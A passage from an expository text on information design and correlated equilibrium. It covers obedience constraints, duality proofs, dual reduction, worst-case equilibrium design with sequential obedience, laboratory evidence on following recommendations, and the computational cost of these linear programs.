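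The government's payoff is the number of firms that invest, so it has no direct preference over whether they invest together. It wants correlation at ε = 0.1 only because correlation relaxes the firms' obedience constraints, and Bergemann and Morris call such a preference instrumental. In the dual, this preference appears as the term ε(λ_1 + λ_2), which enters the right-hand side only when both firms invest. If the government at ε = 0.1 kept joint investment in the bad state as rare as possible, the expected number of investing firms would fall from 1.722 to 1.6875. If at ε = −0.1 it could only make public announcements, the number would fall from 1.45 to 1.409.

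A designer may also care directly about how the players' actions are correlated. Suppose ε = 0 and the government wants at least one firm to invest. In the good state it tells both firms to invest, and in the bad state it tells only one, chosen by a coin toss. A firm told to invest believes the state is good with probability two thirds, which is above its threshold of 0.645, so it invests. At least one firm therefore always invests. If the government instead wants both firms to invest, it should use a public signal, which succeeds with probability 0.775.

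The multipliers at ε = 0.1 are not unique. Any λ_1 and λ_2 that add up to 2.222 and are both at least 1 give the same bound. If each firm tolerated an expected loss of 0.01, the expected number of investors would rise by about 0.022. If only one firm did, the increase would be 0.01, because that firm would have to make the extra investments alone, without the bonus.

Bergemann and Morris state the condition for the private rule the wrong way round. They restrict attention to |ε| ≤ x − ½, where x is the payoff from investing in the good state. Here x = 0.55, so the condition is |ε| ≤ 0.05. But under the rule, neither firm invests in the bad state with probability 1 − 2(0.55 + ε), which is non-negative only if ε ≤ −0.05. At ε = −0.02 the formula would give a probability of −0.06. The government then does best by having at least one firm always invest in the bad state. Exactly one invests with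 probability 0.942 and both with probability 0.058, for a value of 1.529. The dual confirms this with λ = 0.962 and a dual variable of 0.038 on the bad state, which is positive because more probability on that state would now raise the value.

### Beliefs about beliefs

With one receiver, concavification works because the receiver's belief about the state determines the action, and so the designer's payoff v̂(μ). This fails with two firms because a firm's action also depends on what it expects the other firm to do. Under the private rule at ε = −0.1, a firm that hears "invest" believes the state is good with probability 0.69. If it expected the other firm to invest in both states, it would lose 0.031 on average by investing, and would stay out. It is willing to invest because it expects the other firm to stay out whenever the state is bad.

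That depends on what it thinks the other firm believes. Here the firm assigns probability 0.69 to the other firm having also heard "invest", and so holding the same belief of 0.69, and probability 0.31 to the other firm being certain that the state is bad. The other firm has a similar view of the first firm's view, and so on without end. A belief-based method has to choose a distribution over these hierarchies of beliefs. Mathevet, Perego and Taneva (2020), in *On Information Design in Games*, characterize how far a designer can manipulate the hierarchies and describe the optimal distributions with a concave envelope that reduces to Kamenica and Gentzkow's when there is one player.

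The recommendation program does not need belief hierarchies, because player i's beliefs about everyone else are already implicit in the probabilities π(a_i, a_−i, ω). But it assumes that players settle on the equilibrium the designer prefers. At ε = 0.1, for example, a firm that hears the public recommendation would stay out if it expected the other to stay out. The hierarchies help with this problem because Mathevet and colleagues' result holds for several rules about which equilibrium the players reach. They use it to solve an investment game in which the players reach the equilibrium that is worst for the designer.

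The simpler method still works for public announcements, because both firms then share one belief and everyone knows it. At ε = 0.1, both firms are willing to invest when that belief is at least 0.581. The concave closure rises in a straight line from 0 at belief 0 to 2 at belief 0.581, and it equals 1.722 at the prior, as found above. Private rules require that neither firm learn the other's recommendation. In the ε = −0.1 example, a firm that learned its rival had been told "do not invest" would know that the state was bad, and it would not invest.

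### The best correlated equilibrium

When there is only one state, the program finds the best of Aumann's correlated equilibria, and its dual has a single price, equal to the designer's best payoff. Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2005), in *On the Value of Correlation*, use a variant of Aumann's original example, in which one player picks a row and the other a column:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
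| Up | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |

In a Nash equilibrium the players choose independently and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. This game has three, and the two with the highest total payoff, (Up, Left) and (Down, Right), each give 6. The largest total in the game is 8, at (Down, Left), but there each player would gain 1 by switching. A mediator can achieve an expected total of 20/3 by choosing (Up, Left), (Down, Left) and (Down, Right) with equal probability and telling each player only their own action. A row player told "Up" knows that the column player was told "Left" and prefers to obey. A row player told "Down" thinks Left and Right equally likely and expects 2.5 from either action, so is willing to obey. The column player's position is symmetric.

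A multiplier of 2/3 on the row player's "Down" and on the column player's "Left" proves that no mediator can do better. With these multipliers, the right-hand side of the dual constraint is 6 + 2/3 at (Up, Left) and at (Down, Right), 8 − 2/3 − 2/3 at (Down, Left), and 0 at (Up, Right). None exceeds 20/3. Ashlagi and colleagues, whose proofs rely mainly on linear programming duality, show that in any game with two players, two actions each and no negative payoffs, the best correlated equilibrium gives at most 4/3 of the total payoff of the best Nash equilibrium. If one player has a third action, or a third player joins, the ratio has no upper bound.

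### Proving that an obedient rule exists

With one receiver, an obedient rule obviously exists, but with several players it is less clear that all the obedience constraints can hold at once. They can, because John Nash proved that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium. The usual proof of Nash's theorem needs a fixed-point theorem for continuous functions, which seems more than a question about finitely many linear inequalities should require. Hart and Schmeidler (1989), in *Existence of Correlated Equilibria*, and Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, independently proved that correlated equilibria exist using only linear duality and an elementary lemma.

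Take a game with one state and suppose that no obedient rule exists. By Farkas' lemma there are then non-negative multipliers for which

Σ_i Σ_{a_i′≠a_i} λ_i(a_i′|a_i) [u_i(a) − u_i(a_i′, a_−i)] < 0 for every profile a.

The contradiction comes in four steps:

1. Multiply all the multipliers by one small positive number, so that those attached to any given action add up to at most 1. The inequalities still hold.
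2. Treat λ_i(a_i′|a_i) as the probability that player i moves from a_i to a_i′, and let the player stay at a_i with the remaining probability. Repeated moves of this kind form a Markov chain, a random process in which the next position depends only on the current one.
3. Every finite Markov chain has a stationary distribution, which a further move leaves unchanged. Call player i's p_i, and let each player draw an action independently from it.
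4. Player i's action has the same distribution before a move as after it, so the player's expected payoff is the same too, whatever the others do. Each player's term in the inequality therefore averages to zero. But the left-hand side is negative at every profile, so its average cannot be zero.

The distributions p_i need not form an equilibrium, because they depend on the multipliers. For each list of multipliers, there is a distribution under which the weighted sum of the players' gains from deviating is at most zero. Duality then gives a single distribution for which this holds for every list. This last step requires a convex set of distributions. Independent distributions do not form one, since an average of two of them is usually correlated, so the argument does not show that a Nash equilibrium exists. Hart and Schmeidler also extend their result to infinite games, including some that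 have no Nash equilibrium.

In *Properties of Dual Reduction*, Viossat (2003) compares the two proofs and finds them nearly the same. Hart and Schmeidler use a different lemma in place of the one on stationary distributions, but Viossat shows that the two are equivalent. In *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden turn a variant of Hart and Schmeidler's argument into an algorithm.

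Nau and McCardle interpret the multipliers as bets, much as Galperti and colleagues later did for a designer and a receiver. A player who chooses an action should be willing to give up the payoffs of any alternative in exchange for the payoffs of the chosen one. An outside observer offers to make such swaps and sets the stakes λ_i(a_i′|a_i) before seeing what anyone does. Nau and McCardle call a profile jointly coherent if no choice of stakes lets the observer win at that profile without risking a loss at another. They prove that the jointly coherent profiles are exactly those with positive probability in some correlated equilibrium.

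One of their examples is a game of Bernheim's:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| Middle | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

Top is a best reply to Right, Right to Bottom, Bottom to Left, and Left to Top, so reasoning about one player at a time excludes none of these outer actions. Suppose the observer stakes one unit on each alternative to Top, Bottom, Left and Right, and nothing on the alternatives to Middle and Centre. She then wins 3 from the two players together if both choose outer actions, wins 1 if exactly one does, and breaks even at (Middle, Centre), so that profile is the only correlated equilibrium.

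### Dual reduction

If an optimal solution of the dual in the existence proof has λ_i(a_i′|a_i) > 0, then by complementary slackness the corresponding obedience constraint holds with equality in every correlated equilibrium, so player i is indifferent between a_i and a_i′ when recommended a_i. The multipliers do not measure what the designer would gain, because the designer has no objective in this proof.

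Myerson (1997), in *Dual Reduction and Elementary Games*, uses these multipliers to shrink a game. He drops the actions that each player's Markov chain eventually stops visiting, and replaces each smallest set that the chain cannot leave with one new action, which draws from the stationary distribution on that set. Any correlated equilibrium of the reduced game is also one of the original game. Repeating the reduction eventually produces an "elementary" game, in which some correlated equilibrium satisfies every obedience constraint strictly. Deleting a weakly dominated action, one that another strategy always matches or beats, is a special case of this reduction.

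Myerson works through this game:

| | c2 | d2 |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | 7, 0 | 2, 5 |
| d1 | 4, 3 | 6, 1 |

In one optimal dual solution, player 1 moves from c1 to d1 with probability 1 and back with probability 0.4, and player 2 moves from c2 to d2 with probability 0.6 and back with probability 0.8. At (c1, c2), player 1 loses 3 by moving, and player 2 has an expected gain of 5 × 0.6 = 3. The weighted gains and losses also cancel at the other three profiles. All four multipliers are positive, so each player must be indifferent after every recommendation. Player 1 is indifferent only if the probability of c2 is 4/7 after either recommendation, so recommendations carry no information about the other player's action. The only correlated equilibrium is therefore the Nash equilibrium, in which player 1 chooses c1 with probability 2/7 and player 2 chooses c2 with probability 4/7. These are the stationary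 distributions of the two chains, and the reduced game has one action for each player.

The same reasoning applies to any game with a unique correlated equilibrium. Viossat shows that in such a game, a dual reduction that uses as many positive multipliers as possible leaves one profile. The players randomize independently in that profile, so the unique correlated equilibrium must be a Nash equilibrium. Viossat's later *Properties and applications of dual reduction* presents this argument as a linear programming proof of a known fact.

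Dual reduction is more doubtful as a way of choosing among equilibria. Myerson applies it to a version of rock-paper-scissors, due to Shapley, in which a win pays 1 and both players get 0 for a tie or a loss. A mediator can choose each of the six profiles that are not ties with equal probability, which gives each player ½. Dual reduction discards this equilibrium and keeps only independent, uniform play, which gives each player ⅓. Myerson's reason is that the better equilibrium may be "imperfect in some sense", since a player who hears a recommendation is indifferent between following it and switching to one particular other action. Viossat is sceptical because the procedure lacks a clear motivation and can reduce the same game in more than one way, but considers the mathematics useful for studying the geometry of correlated equilibria.

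### What survives an uncertain state

The existence proof carries over almost unchanged. A player who does not know the state cannot make a deviation depend on it, so the multipliers define the same kind of Markov chain on the player's actions. If we set v = 0 and average the dual constraint for a state ω over independent draws from the stationary distributions, every deviation term vanishes, and what is left is γ(ω) ≥ 0. This holds in each state separately. The dual objective therefore cannot fall below zero. If no Bayes correlated equilibrium existed, it could fall without limit, so at least one must exist. (A quicker route is to let the designer reveal nothing. The players then face a game with average payoffs and no state, and any correlated equilibrium of that game will do.)

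Dual reduction also works when only the designer knows the state, because Myerson's proof relies on players' deviations, which do not depend on the state. Often the game is already elementary, so there is nothing to reduce. This is true of the two-firm example at ε = 0.1 or −0.1, because full disclosure makes it strictly best for both firms to invest in the good state and stay out in the bad one.

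More changes when players have private information that they must be willing to report. The honesty constraints then have multipliers as well, and these define a second Markov chain, on a player's types. In the notes *Dual Reduction and Elementary Games with Senders and Receivers* (2023), Myerson gives an example with an informed sender and a receiver who acts. The sender has three equally likely types, and a cell gives the sender's payoff and then the receiver's:

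| Sender's type | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 |
| Left | 9, 9 | 8, 8 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Right | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 8, 8 | 9, 9 |

If the mediator could see the sender's type, it would recommend a for Left and d for Right. If it has to ask, the bad type can claim to be Left or Right. To keep the bad type honest, the mediator must recommend a or d for it at least as often as for each good type, so the bad type accounts for at least a third of the cases in which the mediator recommends a or d. But the receiver will follow a, rather than switch to b, only if the chance of the bad type is at most a quarter, and the same goes for d and c. So no incentive-compatible rule recommends a or d. The dual multipliers move the receiver from a to b and from d to c, and move the bad type to Left and Right. In the symmetric reduced game, the sender has two types, each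 a mixture of two thirds good and one third bad, and the receiver has only b and c.

Myerson's notes *Dual Reduction of Bayesian Games* (2025) extend the method to players who both hold information and act. Myerson suggests that when the chain merges several types, the merged type omits the player's "socially inaccessible" information, which no mediator could get the player to reveal usefully. The betting interpretation also extends to these players. Nau's *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* (1992) derives communication equilibrium, in which players must be willing to report honestly and obey the mediator, from the requirement that an outside observer cannot make a riskless profit from the players.

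## Which equilibrium is played, and whether people follow recommendations

The recommendation program finds the best outcome that some equilibrium can produce, but players may settle on a different equilibrium. With one receiver, this matters only when the receiver is indifferent between actions, and the designer can usually break the tie by giving up a small amount of payoff. With several players, the designer can lose the entire payoff.

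In the previous section's example, each of the two firms earns an extra ε = 0.1 if both invest. Under the best rule, the government publicly announces "invest" always in the good state and with probability 0.722 in the bad one. After that announcement, each firm puts the chance of the good state at 0.581. If both invest, they break even. A firm that invests alone misses the bonus and loses 0.1 on average, so if each firm expects the other to stay out, both stay out. The expected number of investing firms is 0 instead of 1.722. Announcing "invest" slightly less often in the bad state does not help, because a firm still loses by investing alone until it puts the chance of the good state at 0.645.

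The bonus causes this problem. At ε = −0.1, where the firms compete, a firm that hears "do not invest" knows that the state is bad and stays out whatever its rival does. So the worst case for a firm that hears "invest" is that its rival obeys. If the government tells each firm to invest in the bad state with probability slightly below 0.45, investing is strictly best even in that case, and obedience is the only equilibrium.

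### Guarding against the worst equilibrium

Suppose the government expects the firms to play whichever equilibrium is worst for it. With public announcements, it must make investing worthwhile for a firm that expects to invest alone. It can then announce "invest" with probability at most 0.55 in the bad state, which gives an expected 1.55 investing firms. (Here and below, the government has to stay a hair under the stated probabilities so that firms strictly prefer to invest. The values are limits that it can approach as closely as it likes.)

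Private recommendations do better. The government can persuade firm 1 without relying on firm 2, by recommending investment always in the good state and with probability 0.55 in the bad state. Firm 1 then invests when told to, whatever it expects firm 2 to do. Knowing this, firm 2 expects the bonus whenever firm 1 is told to invest, so it will follow a recommendation to invest that comes with probability 0.55 + 0.1 × 1.55 = 0.705 in the bad state. The expected number of investing firms is 1 + ½(0.55 + 0.705) = 1.6275.

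That is the most the government can guarantee with only the words "invest" and "do not invest". Each firm then has just one signal that leads it to invest, so the same firm must always be willing to invest even if the other does not. If the firms took turns in that position without knowing whose turn it was, both would need less persuading. This requires more than two signals and raises the value to 1.632.

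The revelation argument fails here. Merging all the signals that lead to the same action preserves the equilibrium the designer wanted, but it may discard information that ruled out other equilibria.

### Whitmeyer's theorem

Whitmeyer (2026), in *What it is to Obey*, considers a designer who judges a signalling rule by the set of payoffs that its equilibria could give her. Her evaluation can be any continuous function of that set that lies between the worst payoff and the best, such as the worst payoff itself or the average of the two. Whitmeyer proves that restricting attention to obedient recommendations is harmless in every game with an uncertain state if and only if the designer evaluates each set by its best payoff.

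One direction is the familiar revelation argument. For the other, Whitmeyer constructs a game with hidden roles. Each of two players has two actions, and the state determines which of them is that player's target. The state also makes one player the leader and the other the follower, with equal probability. Leaders care only about their own target, while followers also care about what the leader does:

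| Own action | Other player's action | Payoff as leader | Payoff as follower | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Target | Not target | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Not target | Target | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Not target | Not target | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the designer gets 1 if both players choose their targets, 0 if neither does, and −½ if only one does. To get 1 for certain, she must tell each player the target. With two actions there are only two possible recommendations, so they cannot also reveal the roles. Players who don't know their roles act on the average payoffs, under which each wants only to match the other. Both obeying is then an equilibrium that gives the designer 1, but both doing the opposite is also an equilibrium and gives her 0. If she also announces the roles, the leader chooses the target whatever the follower does, the follower's best reply is to do the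 same, and this is the only equilibrium.

Whitmeyer extends this to any finite set of payoffs by arranging more actions around a circle. For every evaluation other than the best payoff, there is a two-player game in which richer signals guarantee the designer her maximum and recommendations alone fall short of it by a fixed amount. The theorem shows only that such games exist, so recommendations can still be good enough in a particular game, as they are for the competing firms at ε = −0.1.

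The answer changes when there is no uncertain state and signals only coordinate. A designer who looks at the worst equilibrium then loses nothing by using obedient recommendations. Players can always ignore their signals and play any Nash equilibrium, so no rule can lift the worst case above the worst Nash equilibrium, and independent recommendations drawn from that equilibrium match it. Whitmeyer assumes that the evaluation never falls when the designer's payoffs rise, and finds that recommendations suffice exactly when it has the form

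max{worst payoff, h(best payoff)},

where h is continuous and increasing and never exceeds its argument. This covers pure optimism and pure pessimism, and also a designer who subtracts a fixed penalty from the best payoff but never goes below the worst. It excludes the average of the best and worst payoffs.

The proof for these games builds on an example from a 2002 working paper by Indrajit Ray. Two players choose x or y. They get 4/3 each if both choose x and 5 each if both choose y. If they differ, the one who chose x gets 7 and the other gets 2. A mediator recommends x to both with probability 1/8, and x to one and y to the other with probability 7/16 each way. It is a strict equilibrium for both players to obey, but also for both to do the opposite of what they are told. A player told x who expects the other to disobey thinks the other will choose x with probability 7/9, and y is the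 better reply whenever that probability is above 3/4. Each player gets 4.56 on average if both disobey and 4.10 if both obey. A different device, with three signals per player, can produce the obedient outcome without allowing the disobedient one.

### Sequential obedience

Whitmeyer's result rules out the ordinary recommendation program for a pessimistic designer, though not linear programming itself. The earliest solutions for such designers covered special games, such as the symmetric investment game with two players and two states that Mathevet and colleagues solved, where the optimal private signals lead either both players or neither to act. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2024), in *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, found a general method for supermodular games in which each player either acts or does not. In a supermodular game of this kind,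 a player gains more from acting the more others act. These games always have a smallest equilibrium, which the players reach if everyone starts out inactive and switches only when they gain by it. This is the worst equilibrium for a designer who wants players to act.

The method replaces each recommended action profile with an ordered list of the players who are to act. With two players the possible lists are the empty one, 1, 2, 12 and 21. Let ρ(τ, ω) be the joint probability of list τ and state ω, and let d_i(S, ω) be player i's gain from acting when exactly the players in S also act. Sequential obedience requires

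Σ_ω Σ_{τ containing i} ρ(τ, ω) d_i(players before i in τ, ω) ≥ 0 for every player i.

A player who learns only that they are on the list, not their position, must be willing to act even if nobody after them does. The order is used only to check that action can spread when nobody is acting at first, and players don't move in sequence.

The gains d_i are fixed numbers, so the constraint is linear in ρ. The designer now solves this program:

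maximize Σ_{τ, ω} v(a(τ), ω) ρ(τ, ω)
subject to Σ_τ ρ(τ, ω) = μ0(ω) for every ω,
sequential obedience for every player,
Σ_ω Σ_{τ without i} ρ(τ, ω) d_i(players in τ, ω) ≤ 0 for every i,
ρ(τ, ω) ≥ 0 for every τ and ω,

where a(τ) is the profile in which exactly the players in τ act. The fourth line is the ordinary obedience constraint for players told not to act. The ordinary constraint for those told to act is missing because sequential obedience implies it. Morris and colleagues prove that the outcomes satisfying these constraints are exactly those that the smallest equilibrium can produce or come arbitrarily close to, provided that in at least one state every player gains from acting alone.

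To see why sequential obedience is necessary, we can take any signals, start with nobody acting, let players switch one at a time, whenever a player strictly prefers to switch given who has already switched, and record the order. Averaging this preference over all the occasions on which a player switches gives that player's constraint.

For the two firms at ε = 0.1, consider a rule under which both invest in the good state and, with probability p, in the bad state, with either order equally likely. A firm's gain from investing averages 0.6 in the good state (0.55 if first, 0.65 if second) and −0.95 in the bad one. Sequential obedience therefore requires 0.6 − 0.95p ≥ 0, so p can be at most 0.632, and the expected number of investing firms is then 1.632. The dual proves that no other rule does better, using a multiplier of 2/1.9, or 1.053, on each firm's sequential obedience constraint. In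 the bad state, the right-hand side of the dual constraint is 0 if both firms invest and −0.053 if one does, so the state price is 0. In the good state, the price is 2 + 1.2 × 1.053 = 3.263. Each state has probability one half, so the dual value is also 1.632.

| Equilibrium the government counts on | Signals | Probability of investing in the bad state | Expected number of investing firms |
|---|---|---|---|
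| Its preferred one | Public announcement | 0.722 | 1.722 |
| The worst | Any private signals | 0.632 | 1.632 |
| The worst | Private "invest" or "do not invest" | 0.55 and 0.705 | 1.628 |
| The worst | Public announcement | 0.55 | 1.55 |

Guarding against the worst equilibrium thus lowers the expected number of investing firms by about 0.09 if the government can use any private signals, and by about twice that if it must make a public announcement. A public announcement was optimal under the preferred equilibrium, but private signals are better under the worst one, even though the firms always end up taking the same action.

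### Signals that make investment spread

The proof that sequential obedience is sufficient constructs the signals. Applied to the two firms, it works as follows:

1. In the bad state, the government announces with probability slightly above 0.368 that the state is bad, and neither firm invests.
2. Otherwise, it draws a starting number m, which can be 0, 1, 2 and so on, with each number only slightly less likely than the one before. It puts the firms in random order and privately sends m + 1 to the first and m + 2 to the second.
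3. In a small fraction of good-state cases, it sends the number 1 to both firms instead. This fraction is small, but still much larger than the probability of any particular starting number.

A firm with the number 1 is almost certain that the state is good, so it invests whatever the other does. A firm with the number 2 thinks the other is about equally likely to have 1, and so invest, or to have 3. Because p is below 0.632, investing is profitable on average for a firm with 2 even if a firm with 3 stays out. A firm with 3 can then expect a firm with 2 to invest, and the same reasoning applies to each higher number. In the only equilibrium, every firm that receives a number invests. The idea goes back to Ariel Rubinstein's "electronic mail game" of 1989, in which players' doubts about what others know also spread step by step.

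This requires the firms to follow a chain of reasoning that can be arbitrarily long, and the designer to use many signals. Morris and colleagues show that finitely many signals are enough in any given case, and that Mathevet and colleagues' solution to the symmetric game uses far fewer than the general construction. The smallest number needed is an open question.

### When everyone should move together

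The two-firm problem is easier to solve because the firms' gains add up to the same total in whichever order they switch. This makes it a potential game, and the running total is its potential. Moving both firms from staying out to investing adds 0.55 + 0.65 = 1.2 to the potential in the good state and −1 − 0.9 = −1.9 in the bad one. The designer can treat these as the payoffs of a single imaginary receiver, who invests in the bad state with probability at most 1.2/1.9 = 0.632, the same answer as before.

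Morris and colleagues prove that the shortcut gives the optimum under two further conditions. First, the potential must be convex, meaning that when only some players switch, it changes by at most their proportional share of the change when all switch. This holds here because one firm's share is half, and 0.55 ≤ 0.6 and −1 ≤ −0.95. Second, the designer's payoff must satisfy a similar condition, which it does because the government's payoff is the number of firms that invest. Some optimal rule then has either all players act or none.

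It is unsurprising for identical firms to invest together, but less so for different ones. In the paper's main example, investing costs one firm 7 and the other 8. Each gains 3 if the other invests and 9 if the state is good, and the two states are equally likely. If the firms play the equilibrium the designer prefers, her best plan is for the low-cost firm to always invest, and for the other to always invest in the good state and 80% of the time in the bad one, for an average of 1.9 investing firms. If they play the worst equilibrium, the best average she can achieve is 1.5, with both firms investing together in the good state and half the time in the bad one. The difference in costs affects only the hidden order, in which the low-cost firm comes first two thirds of the time.

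*Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (Farhadi and Chli, 2026) gives a simple procedure that scores each state, sorts the states by score, and has everyone act in those above a threshold, with a lottery in at most one state. In simulations of vaccination and technology adoption, the procedure matches the solution of the linear program. Imposing only the ordinary obedience constraints overstates the welfare that cautious players would produce.

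If players might pass their signals on to one another in whatever way is worst for the designer, she can do no better than with a public signal, so the government again gets only 1.55. With more than two actions, a version of sequential obedience is still necessary, but Morris and colleagues do not expect it to be sufficient in general. *Informational Puts* (2024) shows that the designer can do better in dynamic games where players choose between two actions and she can prepare information that she releases only if play departs from the plan. In the supermodular case, the gap between the best and the worst equilibrium disappears.

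### What people do in the laboratory

These formulations assume that people will follow a recommendation when it is in their interest to do so. Economists have mostly tested this with the game of Chicken, in which each of two players would like to be aggressive while the other gives way, but both do badly if both are aggressive. The players know the state, so recommendations serve only to coordinate their actions.

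Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended play and correlated equilibria*, privately recommended actions from a correlated equilibrium that would have paid each player 31.1 on average, compared with 20.4 in the mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium. Subjects followed about 80% of the recommendations, and their average earnings fell between these two amounts. They were reluctant to follow certain recommendations when playing against other people. When they played against robots that always obeyed, play matched the correlated equilibrium, even when the robots' earnings went to human subjects. Cason and Sharma conclude that subjects deviated because they were unsure what others would do, not because they cared about others' payoffs.

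Their equilibrium was also good for the players, so subjects may simply have been chasing higher payoffs. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, separated the two explanations. In their version, both players get 7 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and otherwise the defector gets 9 and the cooperator 3. They ran 16 sessions with 12 subjects each. Every subject played 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without, against changing opponents. The experimenters announced the probabilities of the recommendations, told subjects that following was optional, and used one of four sets of recommendations in each session:

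| Recommendations | Both defect / one defects / both cooperate | Obedient? | Payoff if all obey | Share followed | Share expected if subjects ignored them | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0 / 1 / 0 | Yes | 6.00 | 67.2% | 50.0% | 5.65 |
| Good | 0 / 0.67 / 0.33 | Yes | 6.33 | 73.3% | 53.1% | 5.44 |
| Bad | 0.2 / 0.8 / 0 | Yes | 4.80 | 54.1% | 48.3% | 5.18 |
| Very good | 0 / 0.2 / 0.8 | No | 6.80 | 59.9% | 58.0% | 5.35 |

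The sixth column assumes that subjects randomize as in the mixed Nash equilibrium, which gives a payoff of 5.4. Subjects earned 5.39 without recommendations, and there were no statistically significant differences in payoffs among the four treatments. Even with the good recommendations, both players obeyed in only 53% of pairs.

Subjects largely ignored the very good recommendations. Following these would have made them better off, but a selfish player who is told to cooperate should disobey. Subjects also largely ignored the bad recommendations, even though these satisfy every obedience constraint strictly. The second result is awkward for information design, because a designer in the linear program can pursue aims that hurt the players as long as every obedience constraint holds.

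Part of the explanation is that when some subjects disobey, others have less reason to obey. Given how often opponents actually obeyed, a subject told to defect would earn about 6.6 by obeying and 5.9 by disobeying under the good recommendations, but about 5.4 either way under the bad ones. If everyone else had followed the bad recommendations, obeying would have earned 6 and disobeying 5.67, so a few disobedient opponents were enough to eliminate the advantage of obeying.

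Optimal rules usually leave no margin for obedience, since the binding obedience constraints make players exactly indifferent. A cautious designer can add a margin by accepting a lower value of the objective. In the two-firm example, the multipliers found earlier imply that guaranteeing each firm an expected gain of 0.01 from obeying lowers the expected number of investing firms by about 0.022. The program does not determine how large the margin should be, and the experiments suggest that the right size depends on what people believe about one another.

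More recent work compares public and private recommendations under uncertainty. The pre-registered plan for *Optimal (mis)coordination under uncertainty* describes an investment game that makes this comparison both when players want to match each other and when they want to differ. The theory favours public signals in the first case and private ones in the second. In a laboratory experiment on the same question, public messages persuaded best when players wanted to match, as predicted, but worked as well as private ones when they wanted to differ.

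## How large the program is and when it can be solved quickly

The programs so far have been small enough to solve by hand, but the number of variables grows exponentially with the number of players. If n players have two actions each and there are two states, the recommendation program has 2ⁿ⁺¹ variables, one for each combination of an action profile and a state. That is 2,048 variables for 10 players, about 2.1 million for 20, and about 2.1 billion for 30.

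The number of constraints hardly grows. With 30 players there are two obedience constraints per player and two prior constraints, which makes 62, apart from the requirement that no probability is negative. The dual therefore has 62 variables and 2.1 billion constraints. (Payoffs that are concave in each player's own action offer another way around the size problem, which a later section covers.)

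With 30 firms, the program has 2.1 billion variables, but a basic solution has at most 62 positive ones. Suppose the firms face the investment decision from the earlier sections with no bonus for investing together, and the government gets 1 if at least 20 of them invest. In the good state it tells them all to invest. In the bad state it can tell each firm to invest with probability at most 0.55, so at most 16.5 firms invest on average, and the probability that 20 or more invest is at most 16.5/20 = 0.825. To reach this bound, the government splits the firms into three groups of ten. With probability 0.825 it tells two groups chosen at random to invest, and otherwise it tells nobody to. Across both states, at least 20 firms invest with probability ½(1 + 0.825) = 0.9125, and only five variables are positive.

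The program can also be much smaller if the firms are identical. The government loses nothing by choosing only how many firms should invest in each state and then picking them at random. This version has 62 variables and four constraints. If the firms differ, which ones invest matters, and the government needs a method that does not list every profile.

### Solving a program without writing it down

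Computer scientists usually call a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. The ellipsoid method can solve the dual in polynomial time even when nobody could write down all its constraints. It works as follows:

1. Start with a ball large enough to contain an optimal list of prices and multipliers.
2. Test the centre. If it violates a constraint, every solution lies on the other side, so discard the half of the ball on the wrong side. If it satisfies all the constraints, discard the half where the dual objective is higher.
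3. Enclose the remaining half in the smallest possible ellipsoid, which is a stretched ball, and go back to step 2.

With 62 variables, each round shrinks the volume by at least 0.8%, so about 18,000 rounds are enough to shrink it by a factor of 10^62, the same reduction as dividing its width by ten in every direction. The number of rounds depends on the number of variables and the required precision, but not on the number of constraints.

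Step 2 requires a separation oracle, a procedure that either confirms that a point satisfies every constraint or returns a constraint that the point violates. In the dual, the state price γ(ω) must be at least the designer's payoff plus the multiplier terms at every action profile, so the oracle only needs to find the profile where this sum is largest and compare the sum with γ(ω). Finding this profile is the problem of the imaginary agent from the section on several players, who controls everyone's actions. If we can solve the agent's problem quickly, we can solve the dual quickly. Each profile that the oracle returns corresponds to one variable of the recommendation program, and keeping only those variables leaves a small program with the same optimal value.

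In the example with 30 firms, suppose the current centre assigns a multiplier λ_i to firm i's recommendation to invest, and zero to the recommendation not to. In the bad state, the agent gets 1 if at least 20 firms invest and loses λ_i for each firm i that does. For any number of investing firms, it is best to pick those with the lowest multipliers, so after sorting the firms, the oracle compares 31 sets instead of about a billion. If every λ_i is 1/20, the largest value is 0 in the bad state and 1 + 30 × 0.55/20 = 1.825 in the good one. The bound is half of 1.825, or 0.9125, which proves that the rule above is optimal.

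Conversely, Martin Grötschel, László Lovász and Alexander Schrijver showed that a fast method for optimizing over a region yields a fast separation oracle for it. One can therefore prove that a design problem is hard by proving that its separation problem is hard.

### Finding some equilibrium and finding the best one

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden applied this approach to correlated equilibrium, where there is only one state. They note that the linear program can be solved in time polynomial in the size of its input, but "for the wrong reason", because the input is enormous. A full payoff table for 30 players with two actions each has about 32 billion entries. They therefore study games with short descriptions, such as graphical games, in which each player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of a few neighbours, and congestion games, in which players choose among shared resources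 such as roads.

The "ellipsoid against hope" algorithm uses the ellipsoid method to search for multipliers that Hart and Schmeidler's existence proof shows cannot exist. For any proposed multipliers, the proof supplies a distribution in which players act independently and the deviation terms, weighted by the multipliers, average to zero. The multipliers therefore violate the average of the dual constraints under that distribution, and this average serves as the cut. After polynomially many rounds, no multipliers satisfy all the cuts, and some mixture of the distributions that produced them is a correlated equilibrium.

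Noah Stein, Pablo Parrilo and Asuman Ozdaglar showed in 2010 that this procedure can fail to find an exact equilibrium, though a small change makes it find approximate ones. Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2010), in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*, repaired it by using single profiles as cuts. This works because if an average of constraints fails, at least one of those constraints fails. The equilibria found this way also give positive probability to only polynomially many profiles.

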